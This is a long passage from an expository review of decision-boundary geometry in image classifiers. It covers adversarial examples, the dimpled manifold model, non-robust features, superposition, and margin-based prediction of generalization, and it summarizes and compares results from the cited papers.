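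Tilting remains a conjecture for deep networks. Tanay and Griffin suggest that adversarial examples result from a nonlinear form of tilting, and *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) adds that adversarial training may remove the tilt. In favour of the idea, Fawzi and colleagues found that boundaries curve most in directions where images differ little. But Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that on MNIST and ImageNet the boundary is farthest away at high frequencies, where images vary least. A single tilted boundary also can't explain why Paiton and colleagues found a nearby boundary in fifty directions around each CIFAR-10 image.

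### The dimpled manifold model

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose a version for curved boundaries. They assume that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a possibly curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. In their model, training first moves the boundary close to the manifold and almost parallel to it. The boundary then forms shallow dimples that take it below the samples of one class and above those of the other. The shortest path from a sample to the boundary is perpendicular to the manifold and leads to inputs that are not natural images.

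They argue that a network can use the extra dimensions to make learning easier. If the score changes steeply perpendicular to the manifold, shallow dimples are enough to put each sample on the correct side of the boundary. Adversarial training then deepens the dimples.

On this view, a short distance shows which side of the manifold the boundary is on, and the direction in which an image crosses the boundary need not correspond to any feature of the image. Shamir and colleagues also reinterpret the experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on adversarial images with wrong labels. They argue that the perturbations move the two classes to opposite sides of the manifold, and that a second network that fits these shifted images forms nearly the same dimples as the first.

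Both phases are visible in two- and three-dimensional examples. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell rapidly during the first few epochs and then fluctuated. This fits the model, but a boundary could move closer to the images without running parallel to the manifold.

Shamir and colleagues therefore compared attacks along the manifold with attacks perpendicular to it. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs it. The table gives the average distances as multiples of the distance for an unrestricted attack. The expected values come from the √(D/m) rule for random subspaces with the same number of dimensions.

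| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the manifold | 16 of 784 | 128 of 3,072 | 3,584 of 150,528 |
| Along the manifold, measured | 3.64 | 6.23 | 5.70 |
| Along the manifold, expected | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Perpendicular to it, measured | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Perpendicular to it, expected | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.01 |

Most of the contrast is due to the number of dimensions, as the expected values show. CIFAR-10 is the only dataset where the boundary is farther away along the manifold than the rule predicts. The angles follow the same pattern. Perturbations are closer to perpendicular to the manifold than random vectors are on CIFAR-10, but less close on MNIST and ImageNet. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST is an exception because a linear classifier can handle it.

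The approximation of the manifold is also coarse. On CIFAR-10, the reported average distance between an image and its reconstruction is 7.88, while the unrestricted attack changes the class with a perturbation of about 0.30. The mean squared error that Shamir and colleagues report implies a smaller distance of about 0.55, but even this is larger than the perturbation. The directions they call "on the manifold" may therefore differ from the manifold's true directions at the image.

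*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports contrary results. Attacks that approximately stayed on the manifold, for example by changing the internal code of an image generator, succeeded more often than attacks that left it. Both sets of results depend on an approximation of the manifold, so neither is decisive.

The theorems also give reason to doubt the proposed mechanism. When data lie in a linear subspace, training doesn't change a two-layer network's weights in the empty directions, those perpendicular to the subspace, so it can make the score steeper there only by activating more neurons. This restriction doesn't apply to the three-dimensional example of Shamir and colleagues, because its data lie on a plane at height 0.5, which does not pass through the origin. Every sample has a nonzero vertical component, so training can change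 the vertical weights. In a space with hundreds of empty dimensions, such an offset would let training change the weights in only one of them.

### Telling leftover weights from features

In directions where the data do not vary, a network keeps its random starting weights, so two networks that start with different weights should have nearby boundaries in unrelated directions. But many adversarial perturbations work on more than one network, as Tramèr and colleagues found on MNIST, and leftover starting weights can't easily explain this. The dimpled manifold model doesn't fully explain it either, and Shamir and colleagues call this the model's main open problem.

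Because of this difference, retraining the network from new starting weights and measuring along the same direction can help explain any short distance. If the boundary is no longer close, the first result probably came from weights left over from initialization. If it is still close, the data or the architecture is a more likely cause, though the direction need not be a discriminative feature. Measuring how much the training data vary along the direction also helps, and requires no retraining.

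### Curved data

The theorems apply to flat data, but the manifold of natural images is probably curved. For curved manifolds, Melamed and colleagues leave open the question of when a small perturbation perpendicular to the manifold at a given sample changes the class. Their proof doesn't carry over because other samples may vary in a direction in which the data near the given sample do not, and training then changes the weights in that direction.

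In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues study two classes of points on two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space. The dataset as a whole varies in every direction. At each sample, the direction perpendicular to the sphere leads to the other class, so a nearby boundary in that direction would reflect a discriminative feature. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples arise naturally from the high-dimensional geometry of the data, an explanation that does not involve leftover weights.

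Two more recent papers do not settle whether training on curved data leaves a nearby boundary in the directions where the data do not vary around a sample. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers convolutional networks with random weights, but training changes the shared filters. Salvatore and colleagues (2026) measure trained networks on real images, but they offer a geometric hypothesis rather than a proof.

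## What distance alone does not show about a feature

The distance to the boundary along a direction is a length, so it depends on the units of the data and on how one measures length. How well a feature predicts the class depends on neither, so two equally informative features can have very different distances, even if the network uses both and the measurement is exact.

### Units and norms

Suppose two coordinates are equally good at separating two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Within each class, the coordinates are independent and normally distributed around y with a standard deviation of 1, so either one alone gives the right class for 84% of samples. The best classifier adds the two coordinates. Its boundary is a distance of 2 from the sample (1, 1) along either axis.

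Now suppose we record the second coordinate in a unit ten times larger, which divides all its values by ten. The coordinate still gives the right class for 84% of samples. But the best classifier now has weights (1, 10), and the sample becomes (1, 0.1). The boundary is still 2 away from the sample along the first axis, but only 0.2 away along the second.

In a classifier that has barely begun training, the same change has the opposite effect. After one gradient step from zero, the weights are proportional to the class averages, (1, 0.1). The boundary is then about 1 away along the first axis and 10 away along the second. Neither distance reflects how informative the second coordinate is.

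Dividing each distance by the standard deviation of the data in that direction removes the effect of units. Both distances are then 2 again for the best classifier. Ilyas and colleagues rescale every feature to variance one for a similar reason. The problem still arises in images when comparing distances across frequencies, because coarse patterns vary much more than fine ones even though all pixels share one unit.

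The choice of norm, the rule for measuring length, can reverse the order of two distances. Suppose a prediction changes if one pixel changes by 0.5, or if 100 other pixels all change by 0.1 together. The single-pixel change is smaller in Euclidean length (0.5 against 1), but the 100-pixel change is smaller if length means the largest change to any pixel (0.1 against 0.5).

For two Gaussian classes, Ilyas and colleagues proved that the damage an attacker can do depends on the mismatch between Euclidean distance and distance measured in the data's standard deviations along each direction. For a fixed total variance, the damage is smallest when the data vary equally in all directions. The shrunken coordinate in the example is vulnerable because a step of 0.2 is short in Euclidean terms but covers two standard deviations. In their model, adversarial training produces a classifier that assumes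 more variance than the data have, which reduces its reliance on such narrow directions.

### Size and predictive value

The size of a feature also affects whether a network uses it. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how often it gives the right class by itself) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They made a feature more available by multiplying it by a constant.

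In one study, researchers trained networks on artificial data with two features in 100 dimensions. The core feature gives the right class 90% of the time. The shortcut feature is larger but no more predictive. The researchers compared how much each network relied on the shortcut with how much the best classifier for the same data would. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the shortcut, and when it was large enough, they did so even if it was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and weaker in networks with purely linear units.

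In images of a circle and a square whose colours predicted the class, a ResNet-18 also relied too heavily on the larger object, even when its colour was the less reliable predictor.

For wide two-layer ReLU networks, Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate rule. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of

a × μ

where a is the feature's size and μ is the distance of each class average from zero, in standard deviations and before scaling. Predictivities of 90% and 85% correspond to μ = 1.28 and μ = 1.04. By this rule, the less predictive feature wins once it is about 1.24 times as large as the other.

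The proof that linear networks have no such bias is weaker than it sounds. In the approximation it uses, the output of a linear network has only one possible shape, so rescaling a feature changes only the overall size of the output, which does not affect the measure of bias. The experiments are better evidence that linear and nonlinear networks differ.

Hermann and colleagues found similar results with real photographs. They trained networks to classify birds in pictures where the background also predicted the type of bird. The networks relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. When the researchers removed patches of the background or its colour, accuracy improved on pictures where bird and background pointed to different classes.

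A feature's size and predictive value are harder to separate in trained networks. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability was higher when the shortcut correlated more strongly with the correct label. If the boundary is distant in some direction, that may only mean that a larger feature was present. The direction may still carry usable information, as the high-frequency patterns of MNIST do.

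### Non-robust features

A feature can also be predictive and used, but so small that a tiny change reverses it. Ilyas and colleagues call such features useful but non-robust. A feature f is robust if it still correlates with the label after the worst permitted shift, that is, if the average of

min y·f(x + δ) over all permitted shifts δ

is positive. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

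Their main evidence is the experiment described at the beginning, in which networks trained only on perturbed images with new labels could still classify ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5.

They chose the new class either at random or by always mapping each class to the same other class. With random choice, the visible content of an image carries almost no information about its new label. With the fixed mapping, the visible content predicts the new label perfectly, but a network that relied on it would misclassify ordinary images.

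| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed new class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The accuracy with fixed new classes is the more convincing result. With random classes, the perturbations may add faint visible cues. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives the example that perturbing a picture of a dog toward the class "plane" might make it slightly bluer, because planes often appear against the sky. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy with random classes. With fixed classes, the image's own content is much stronger than such cues and indicates the wrong class.

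Faint visible cues therefore can't explain the whole result, so the perturbations must also contain non-robust patterns that predict the class. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends this finding to medical images.

### Perturbations without class information

Other perturbations change a network's prediction without containing patterns that networks generally associate with the new class. Nakkiran trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the target and ten more from different starting weights. At each step, the attack altered the image to move the target network's prediction towards a new class while keeping the other ten networks' predictions on the correct class. This discourages patterns that the other networks would also associate with the new class.

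The table compares these perturbations with those of ordinary PGD. In both cases, the new class was the next one in a fixed order, and the perturbations had a Euclidean length of up to 2.5.

| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success against the target network | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Success against a newly trained network | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Accuracy on ordinary images after training on the perturbed ones | 33.2% | 2.8% |
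| Agreement with the shifted labels on ordinary images | 27.3% | 70.8% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's images learned almost nothing from the perturbations. It learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels, so its accuracy fell below the 10% expected from guessing. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for perturbations like these, which exploit a weakness specific to one set of weights.

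Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from features. They noted that a new network learned nothing from the perturbations that failed to transfer, which supports their view that transfer and useful features go together. They also argued that networks trained with fixed new classes follow the non-robust features more than the visible content. In Nakkiran's replication, this held for the Euclidean attack (33.2% to 27.3%), but when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, the networks followed the visible content more (40.4% to 23.7%).

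Nakkiran's result doesn't show which kind of perturbation a margin usually measures. Bugs evidently exist at a length of 2.5, but that is about ten times the distance within which Paiton and colleagues found a boundary for 98 of 100 CIFAR-10 images. The shortest perturbation that crosses the boundary could still follow a feature.

A nearby boundary can also arise when the data contain no fragile features. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish nearly black squares from nearly white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on this task. Once the network had been trained to fit 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 altered its output for almost all test images. The network was still robust after one epoch, so fitting the wrong labels brought the boundary close.

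### Other ways of learning

Even a perturbation that transfers between networks may depend on how those networks learned. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, took images that contained only the non-robust features of a supervised classifier and trained networks on them with three methods that use no labels:

- Contrastive learning teaches a network to recognise altered copies of the same image.
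- Masked image modelling teaches it to fill in missing parts.
- Diffusion models learn to remove noise.

They then trained a linear classifier on each network's activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across all methods, including supervised learning, was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.645 with supervised learning and 0.141 with a diffusion model. Adversarial examples also transferred well between three supervised architectures, but poorly between learning methods, even when the architecture was the same.

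Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning and not "real" features. This conclusion depends on their definition, which requires a truly useful feature to work with every method. Methods that learn without labels unsurprisingly miss these patterns, because the visible content of the images has little to do with the assigned class and nothing directs the network to the faint patterns instead. The experiment shows that such patterns are hard to find without labels, but they may still predict the class.

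Li and colleagues' results also weaken the idea that vulnerability comes from the data alone. Ilyas and colleagues had reported that ordinary training gives a robust network if the images contain only robust features. When Li and colleagues tested such networks with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, accuracy was at most 18.9% for perturbations with a Euclidean length of 0.5.

### Interference between features

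The superposition account described earlier attributes adversarial vulnerability to overlap between features inside the network, which arises when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that vulnerability more than tripled in a small network as superposition formed, but left open how much this effect matters in practice.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis extended this experiment. Their network compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and is trained to reconstruct them. It represents more of the features when they are rarer in the data, so the researchers could control superposition by changing how rare the features were. More superposition generally made the network more vulnerable to adversarial examples, and adversarial training reduced superposition.

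Nobody can control superposition directly in a large network, so the evidence from a ResNet-18 is indirect. It comes from sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. More robust networks were easier to describe this way, which suggests that their features overlap less. PGD also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if the attack activates many features at once. But a single-step attack raised it only to 128, so interference at that stage does not seem to explain every attack.

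Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a revised version of the other superposition paper discussed earlier, calculated which perturbation interference should favour. Their small network compresses the input with a matrix W and then computes each class score with a direction v_k. The best perturbation of a given length for moving an input from class j to class k is proportional to

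Wᵀ(v_k − v_j)

Perturbations found by PGD had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, but this is weak evidence for interference. The network is linear, so the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, which PGD follows in any linear network.

Two other results are more informative. When the compressed layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no perturbation that changed the prediction without changing the true class. Perturbations also transferred more often between networks that had arranged their features similarly. The transfer rate rose from 5% with unrelated features to 98% when correlations in the data forced every network into nearly the same arrangement. Interference can therefore explain why some perturbations transfer, while leftover starting weights cannot.

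In image networks, the effect was strong only under heavy compression. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and measured how well the overlap between class directions predicted how a perturbation affected classes other than its source and target. On CIFAR-10, with a two-dimensional layer before the output, the correlation was 0.89 and accuracy was 58.7%. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16 and accuracy rose to 89.3%. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

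Adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that it can increase or decrease the number of features, depending on the task's difficulty and the network's capacity. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that the decrease happens because adversarial training makes the network drop its non-robust features, which leaves it fewer features to store. Less superposition would then be a result of robustness rather than its cause.

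The accounts interpret a short distance differently. Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's fragility to its size in the data. If interference is the cause instead, the same feature can be fragile in one network and robust in another, depending on which other features overlap with it.

### Excessive invariance

A long distance to the decision boundary can also reflect an error. If a change gives an image a different true class but the network's prediction stays the same, the network is too invariant. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and Papernot, 2019) found that networks trained to resist small perturbations were more prone to this error than ordinary ones.

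Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show that Euclidean length and similar norms don't match what people see. In one of their examples, replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple is a change of length 19, while random noise of the same length is barely visible. A network that ignores every change of that length fails to detect the pineapple, and one that reacts to the pineapple may also react to harmless changes. A distance that always agreed with human judgement would avoid this problem, but they proved that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task, because one could then classify any image by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

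They tested this on MNIST. For each of 100 digits, a program found the most similar training image of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and moved the digit towards it. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. An edit succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

When the program could change each pixel by up to 0.4, it succeeded for 37% of the digits. Edits made by hand succeeded for 88%. On the program's successful edits, an ordinary ResNet-18 agreed with the new human label 51% of the time, while a network designed for robustness agreed 8%of the time. Networks trained against larger perturbations agreed with people less often.

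One network had a certified lower bound on the distance to its decision boundary. Its designers had proved that for 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel alters its correct prediction. The proof is valid, but the network agreed with people on only 12% of the digits edited by hand, because its boundary was far away in directions where the true class changes.

A network can classify ordinary test images accurately by relying on a feature that is robust but does not define the class. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8. Tramèr and colleagues describe a simple dataset in which one coordinate is 0.5 or −0.5 and defines the class, and another is 1 or −1 and nearly always has the same sign as the first. A classifier that uses only the larger coordinate withstands changes of up to 0.99. But a change of just over 0.5 in the smaller coordinate reverses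 the true class, and the classifier's prediction stays the same because its decision boundary is infinitely far away along that coordinate.

Varying the misleading feature during training should help. When Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted the training images, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than an ordinary network.

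### Closeness from the data and from the network

Whether a boundary is too close or too far away depends on where the best possible boundary is. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) analyses this for two classes. It defines a classifier's boundary susceptibility B_r as the probability that a random input has a point with a different predicted class within distance r. This is essentially the share of inputs whose margin is at most r.

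Let E_0 be how much a classifier's ordinary error exceeds that of the best possible classifier, and let E_r be how much its error under the worst shifts of length r exceeds the same benchmark. They proved that

½(E_0 + B_r) ≤ E_r ≤ E_0 + B_r

The proof considers each input separately. If no other predicted class lies within r, the attacker cannot change the prediction, and the input contributes equally to E_0 and E_r. If another predicted class does lie within r, the attacker can always cause an error, whatever the true label. Without an attack, the best classifier errs at that input with probability q, which is at most ½, so the attack raises the error there by 1 − q, which is between ½ and 1.

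E_r splits into two parts. One is the gap between the classifier and the most robust classifier possible, which better training could close. The other is the gap between that most robust classifier and the benchmark, which remains even with exact knowledge of the data distribution.

Some error is unavoidable in small regions where the more likely class differs from that of the surroundings. If a classifier keeps such a region, inputs within r of its edges are susceptible to perturbations. If it erases the region, it misclassifies most of the inputs inside. When the class probabilities change in proportion to distance, erasing a region of width h adds about h² to the ordinary error, while keeping it adds about r to the error under perturbation. For r = 0.01, erasing therefore adds less error for regions narrower than about 0.1, ignoring constant factors. A boundary can thus be far from a sample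 because the classifier leaves out real detail, which makes it more robust.

The same trade-off can prevent a classifier from being both as accurate and as robust as possible. In a one-dimensional example with n training samples and r = 1/√n, Zhang and colleagues show that requiring the best rate of ordinary accuracy increases the excess error under attack by a factor of order n^(1/24). For a million samples, n^(1/24) is about 1.8.

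A simulation with 400 samples compared two classifiers that used the same method but different degrees of smoothing, one chosen for ordinary accuracy and the other for accuracy under attack. At larger radii, the first classifier was much more susceptible, although the second had only modestly higher ordinary error. Both used the same data, so the difference in susceptibility came from the classifier.

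Zhang and colleagues' rates assume that the data fill the whole input space, which rules out empty directions, and their analysis does not cover how neural networks train. They leave open whether susceptibility helps explain why networks are more sensitive in some directions than in others.

Dividing a boundary's closeness into an unavoidable part and a part that comes from the trained network is still useful for images, because people provide an upper limit on the unavoidable part. People rarely change their answer when a CIFAR-10 image changes by a length of 0.25, so a classifier that is accurate and robust at that distance must exist. Nearly all the images that Paiton and colleagues examined had a boundary within 0.25 after ordinary training, so most of that closeness must come from the trained network. But on MNIST, when digits were edited by hand with changes of up to 0.4 per pixel,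 people changed their answer for 88% of them, so a classifier that agreed with people would need a boundary within that distance.

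## Which distances predict accuracy on new data

If distances to the boundary reflect what a network has learned, they should help predict how accurately it classifies new images. To test this, researchers can take a large collection of trained networks, compute a distance for each from the training data alone, and check whether the distances rank the networks by test accuracy.

### Margins along the directions that vary most

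Mouton and colleagues used 550 image networks from a 2020 competition on predicting generalization, the ability to classify new data correctly. The networks are divided into eight tasks. Within a task, all networks were trained on the same dataset to about the same very low loss, but they differ in test accuracy and in settings such as depth and batch size.

For each dataset, Mouton and colleagues kept the three to eight principal components with the highest variance. They chose the number of components from the variances alone, without using the labels. They then ran DeepFool within this subspace for up to 5,000 correctly classified training images and ranked the networks by average distance.

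The table shows Kendall's rank correlation between average distance and test accuracy. This is the share of network pairs that are in the same order when ranked by distance as when ranked by accuracy, minus the share that are in opposite orders. The correlation is 1 if ranking by distance perfectly matches ranking by accuracy, and about 0 for a random ranking.

| Training data | Top components | All input directions | First hidden layer |
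|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| CINIC-10, with batch normalisation | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| CINIC-10, without batch normalisation | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Flowers | 0.80 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Pets | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.60 | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.51 |

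An average of 0.66 means the network with the longer distance was more accurate in about 83% of pairs. For the unrestricted margin, the figure is 62%, not far above guessing.

The last two columns use first-order estimates instead of DeepFool. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) repeated the comparison using DeepFool for all three distances, and the averages were 0.66, 0.19 and 0.53. The unrestricted margin was a slightly worse predictor when measured with DeepFool's more thorough search, so imprecise measurement does not explain its poor result.

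The choice of directions matters more than their number. Mouton found that, in two tasks, distances along ten randomly chosen components predicted accuracy much worse than distances along the top ten. Adding more components to the top ones also weakened the prediction, until it was no better than with the unrestricted margin.

Crossing the boundary along the top components visibly changes an image. In Mouton's examples from CIFAR-10, parts of the picture turned black or changed colour. Some items in the clothing dataset gained faint sleeves, and the network then classified them as pullovers or shirts.

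### Why a longer distance can be better

Mouton and colleagues find that longer distances predict higher accuracy, whereas Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues interpret a short distance along a direction as a sign that the network uses that direction. These findings are compatible because Mouton and colleagues compare networks along the same directions, while Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues compare directions within one network. If several networks all use a feature, the one whose boundary is farther from the samples tolerates more variation in that feature.

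But a network that ignored the top components would also have a very long distance to the boundary along them, and would rank first. Mouton describes an example in which the classes lie at 1 and −1 along one coordinate and the other coordinates are noise. The boundary is at zero, so every sample has a margin of 1 and the amount of noise doesn't affect accuracy. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the top component is the coordinate that separates the classes, and the distance along it is about 1. If the standard deviation is 10, the top component is a noise direction, and the distance along it is very long.

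The method works well on most datasets, so Mouton argues that natural images rarely look like the second case. The ranking therefore depends on the assumption that the directions of greatest variation in the data are useful for telling the classes apart.

### Where the prediction fails

The worst result, 0.23, is hard to explain. The two CINIC-10 tasks use the same small photographs and the same kind of network. The known difference is that only one uses batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. For the networks without it, the prediction improved as Mouton and colleagues added components, but the correlation peaked at only 0.4, with 270 components.

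The same distance can also correspond to different accuracies in networks of different depths. Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained without augmentation, the relationship between distance and accuracy differs between those with two convolutional layers and those with six. Mouton and colleagues saw this pattern in five of the eight tasks.

Mouton also compared networks that differed in only one setting. When only batch size varied, the correlation was 0 on the pets dataset and 1 on augmented CIFAR-10. When only weight decay varied, it ranged from −0.13 to 1. No single setting was responsible for the failures across tasks.

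The competition used a stricter score, which measures how much information a quantity adds about generalization when the networks' settings are already known. This guards against quantities that merely reflect a setting such as the learning rate. In the comparison by Mouton and colleagues, the restricted margin averaged 27.0 on the four tasks reserved for the final test, and the best other method averaged 23.6.

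### Nearer boundaries along middle-ranked components

The boundary is not nearest along the components that predict accuracy best. Mouton and colleagues measured distances in groups of ten components, from the top ten down to those around rank 1,000. In the CINIC-10 networks with batch normalisation, the average distance fell rapidly after the first few groups. It rose again beyond rank 1,000, but the rise may not be real, because DeepFool had difficulty finding boundary crossings within the permitted pixel range there.

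Mouton found a similar pattern in unrestricted perturbations. The analysis covered twelve networks from four tasks, with 10,000 images each, and added up the absolute size of the perturbations along every component:

- The top components, which account for 70% of the variance in the data, contained less than about 1% of the perturbation.
- The middle components, which account for the next 29%, contained the most per component.
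- The lowest components, which account for the last 1%, contained little individually but usually 40% to 80% together.

The last figure depends on adding absolute sizes rather than squares. Suppose a perturbation has size 1 along each of 100 middle components and 0.1 along each of 2,000 low ones. The low components then account for 67% of the sum of absolute sizes but only 17% of the sum of squares.

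The top principal components have the highest variance, and distances to the boundary along them predict accuracy, but the boundary is farther away along them than along middle-ranked components. The fact that these distances predict accuracy does not show that the top components contain the most class information, because principal components are computed without the labels. The high-pass experiment showed that CIFAR-10 images also contain usable information in their finest patterns.

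Differences in variance may explain part of the pattern. Images vary less along the middle components than along the top ones, so the boundary can be nearer in Euclidean distance along a middle component but still more standard deviations away. A network could therefore rely mainly on the top components to classify real images and still be easiest to fool along the middle ones.

The DCT profiles of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues could not have shown this difference on CIFAR-10. Their lowest-frequency block has 192 dimensions across the three colour channels, so it probably includes both the top ten components and many middle-ranked ones.

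### Margins in hidden layers

Before Mouton and colleagues restricted the input margin, Jiang and colleagues predicted generalization from hidden margins. They used the first-order estimate described earlier, with a layer's activations in place of the input, and compared the correct class with the highest-scoring other class.

Networks trained on the same dataset share an input space, but the scale of their hidden layers differs. To remove this difference, Jiang and colleagues divide each distance by √ν, where ν is the sum of the variances of all activations in the layer. If every activation doubles, the distance and √ν both double, so their ratio stays the same.

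They summarized the distances at the input and at each of three hidden layers with five statistics, including the median and quartiles. A linear regression on the logarithms of these 20 numbers predicted the generalization gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. The table shows the adjusted R², roughly the share of the variation in the gap that the regression explains.

| Distances used | 216 convolutional networks, CIFAR-10 | 216 ResNets, CIFAR-10 | 324 ResNets, CIFAR-100 |
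|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers, normalised | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Four layers, not normalised | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Best single layer, normalised | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.95 |

Normalising helped modestly in all three collections. The regression may have removed some of the effect of scale even without normalising, because the difference between the logarithms of two quartiles does not depend on scale. On networks left out of the fitting, the normalised version explained 81% to 96% of the variation.

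This is an easier test than ranking networks by a single average, because the regression is fitted to networks whose gap is already known. When Mouton and colleagues used only the average hidden margin, the result depended on the layer. For the CIFAR-10 networks without augmentation, the correlation was 0.83 at the last layer and 0.58 at the first. For CINIC-10 with batch normalisation, it was 0.11 at the last layer and 0.80 at the first. No known method identifies the best layer in advance.

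Hidden margins also reveal less about features in the data. Each network learns its own activations, so a direction in one network's hidden layer has no fixed counterpart in another network's hidden layer or in the pixels. A large hidden margin shows that the network has separated the classes well at that layer, but not which patterns it used.

### Counting decision regions

In *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) counted regions instead of measuring distance. They drew a straight line between two random training images, classified 200 points along it and counted the unbroken stretches with a single predicted class. The average over 100 such lines is the network's region count. Like the input margin, it depends only on the predicted classes and not on the scale of the weights, but computing it doesn't require searching for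 the nearest point on the decision boundary.

Each architecture was trained on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay. Networks with more regions had larger generalization gaps. The correlation between the number of regions and the gap was 0.98 for each of three architectures, and 0.93 for all three combined.

The counts are small. In one experiment with ResNet-18, lines crossed an average of 3.26 regions at the end of training. If the network classifies both end points correctly, a line between images of different classes must cross at least two regions, and a line between images of the same class at least one. With ten equally common classes, the lowest possible average is 1.9, so the lines crossed an average of about 1.4 more regions than necessary.

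Li and colleagues also explain theoretically why a higher learning rate should reduce the count. In a two-layer ReLU network with one output, the number of regions between two samples is at most the number of neurons active at either sample, plus two. More active neurons also make the loss curve more sharply as the weights change. Training tends to keep this curvature near a level inversely proportional to the learning rate, so a higher rate permits fewer active neurons and therefore fewer regions. However, the resulting bound grows with the number of training samples, so it doesn't explain why the measured counts are so low.

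The correlation is weaker or absent in several cases:

- For VGG-19 on ImageNet, it was 0.78.
- Early in the training of ResNet-18, it was negative (−0.53 after 20 epochs), and it reached 0.98 only after 100.
- Training on randomly cropped and mirrored images reduced the generalization gap more than the change in region count would suggest. The count therefore can't fairly compare networks trained with and without these changes.

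The high correlations may also partly reflect the learning rate, which varied by a factor of 100 and affects both the count and the gap. The competition's stricter score addresses this problem.

A region count contains almost no information about individual features. Moving along the line between two images changes many patterns at once, and the count doesn't show which of them caused a crossing. It also doesn't measure how wide the regions are, so two networks with equal counts can have very different margins.

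### The size of the boundary

*Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (March 2026) proposes measuring how much boundary lies near the data. The points within a small distance ε of a smooth surface fill a volume of about 2ε times the surface's area. The share of random points in a region that fall within ε of the boundary therefore indicates how much boundary the region contains.

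For each network, the researchers drew 100,000 random points and used a single FGSM step to check whether a change of at most 0.003 per pixel value altered the predicted class. One step can miss a crossing, so the method tends to underestimate the size of the boundary. They sampled points around training images, and separately around places where the boundary crosses a line between two images of different classes.

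One paper tested ten networks at each of several rates of dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training. In convolutional networks, the amount of boundary around the training images was lowest at or just below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. On MNIST with the Adam optimiser, for example, the minimum came at a rate of 0.3 and the best accuracy at about 0.4. But the amount of boundary between the classes generally rose with dropout. The paper's summary that boundary volume is inversely proportional to accuracy is therefore too strong, since it fits only the region around the training images, and only roughly.

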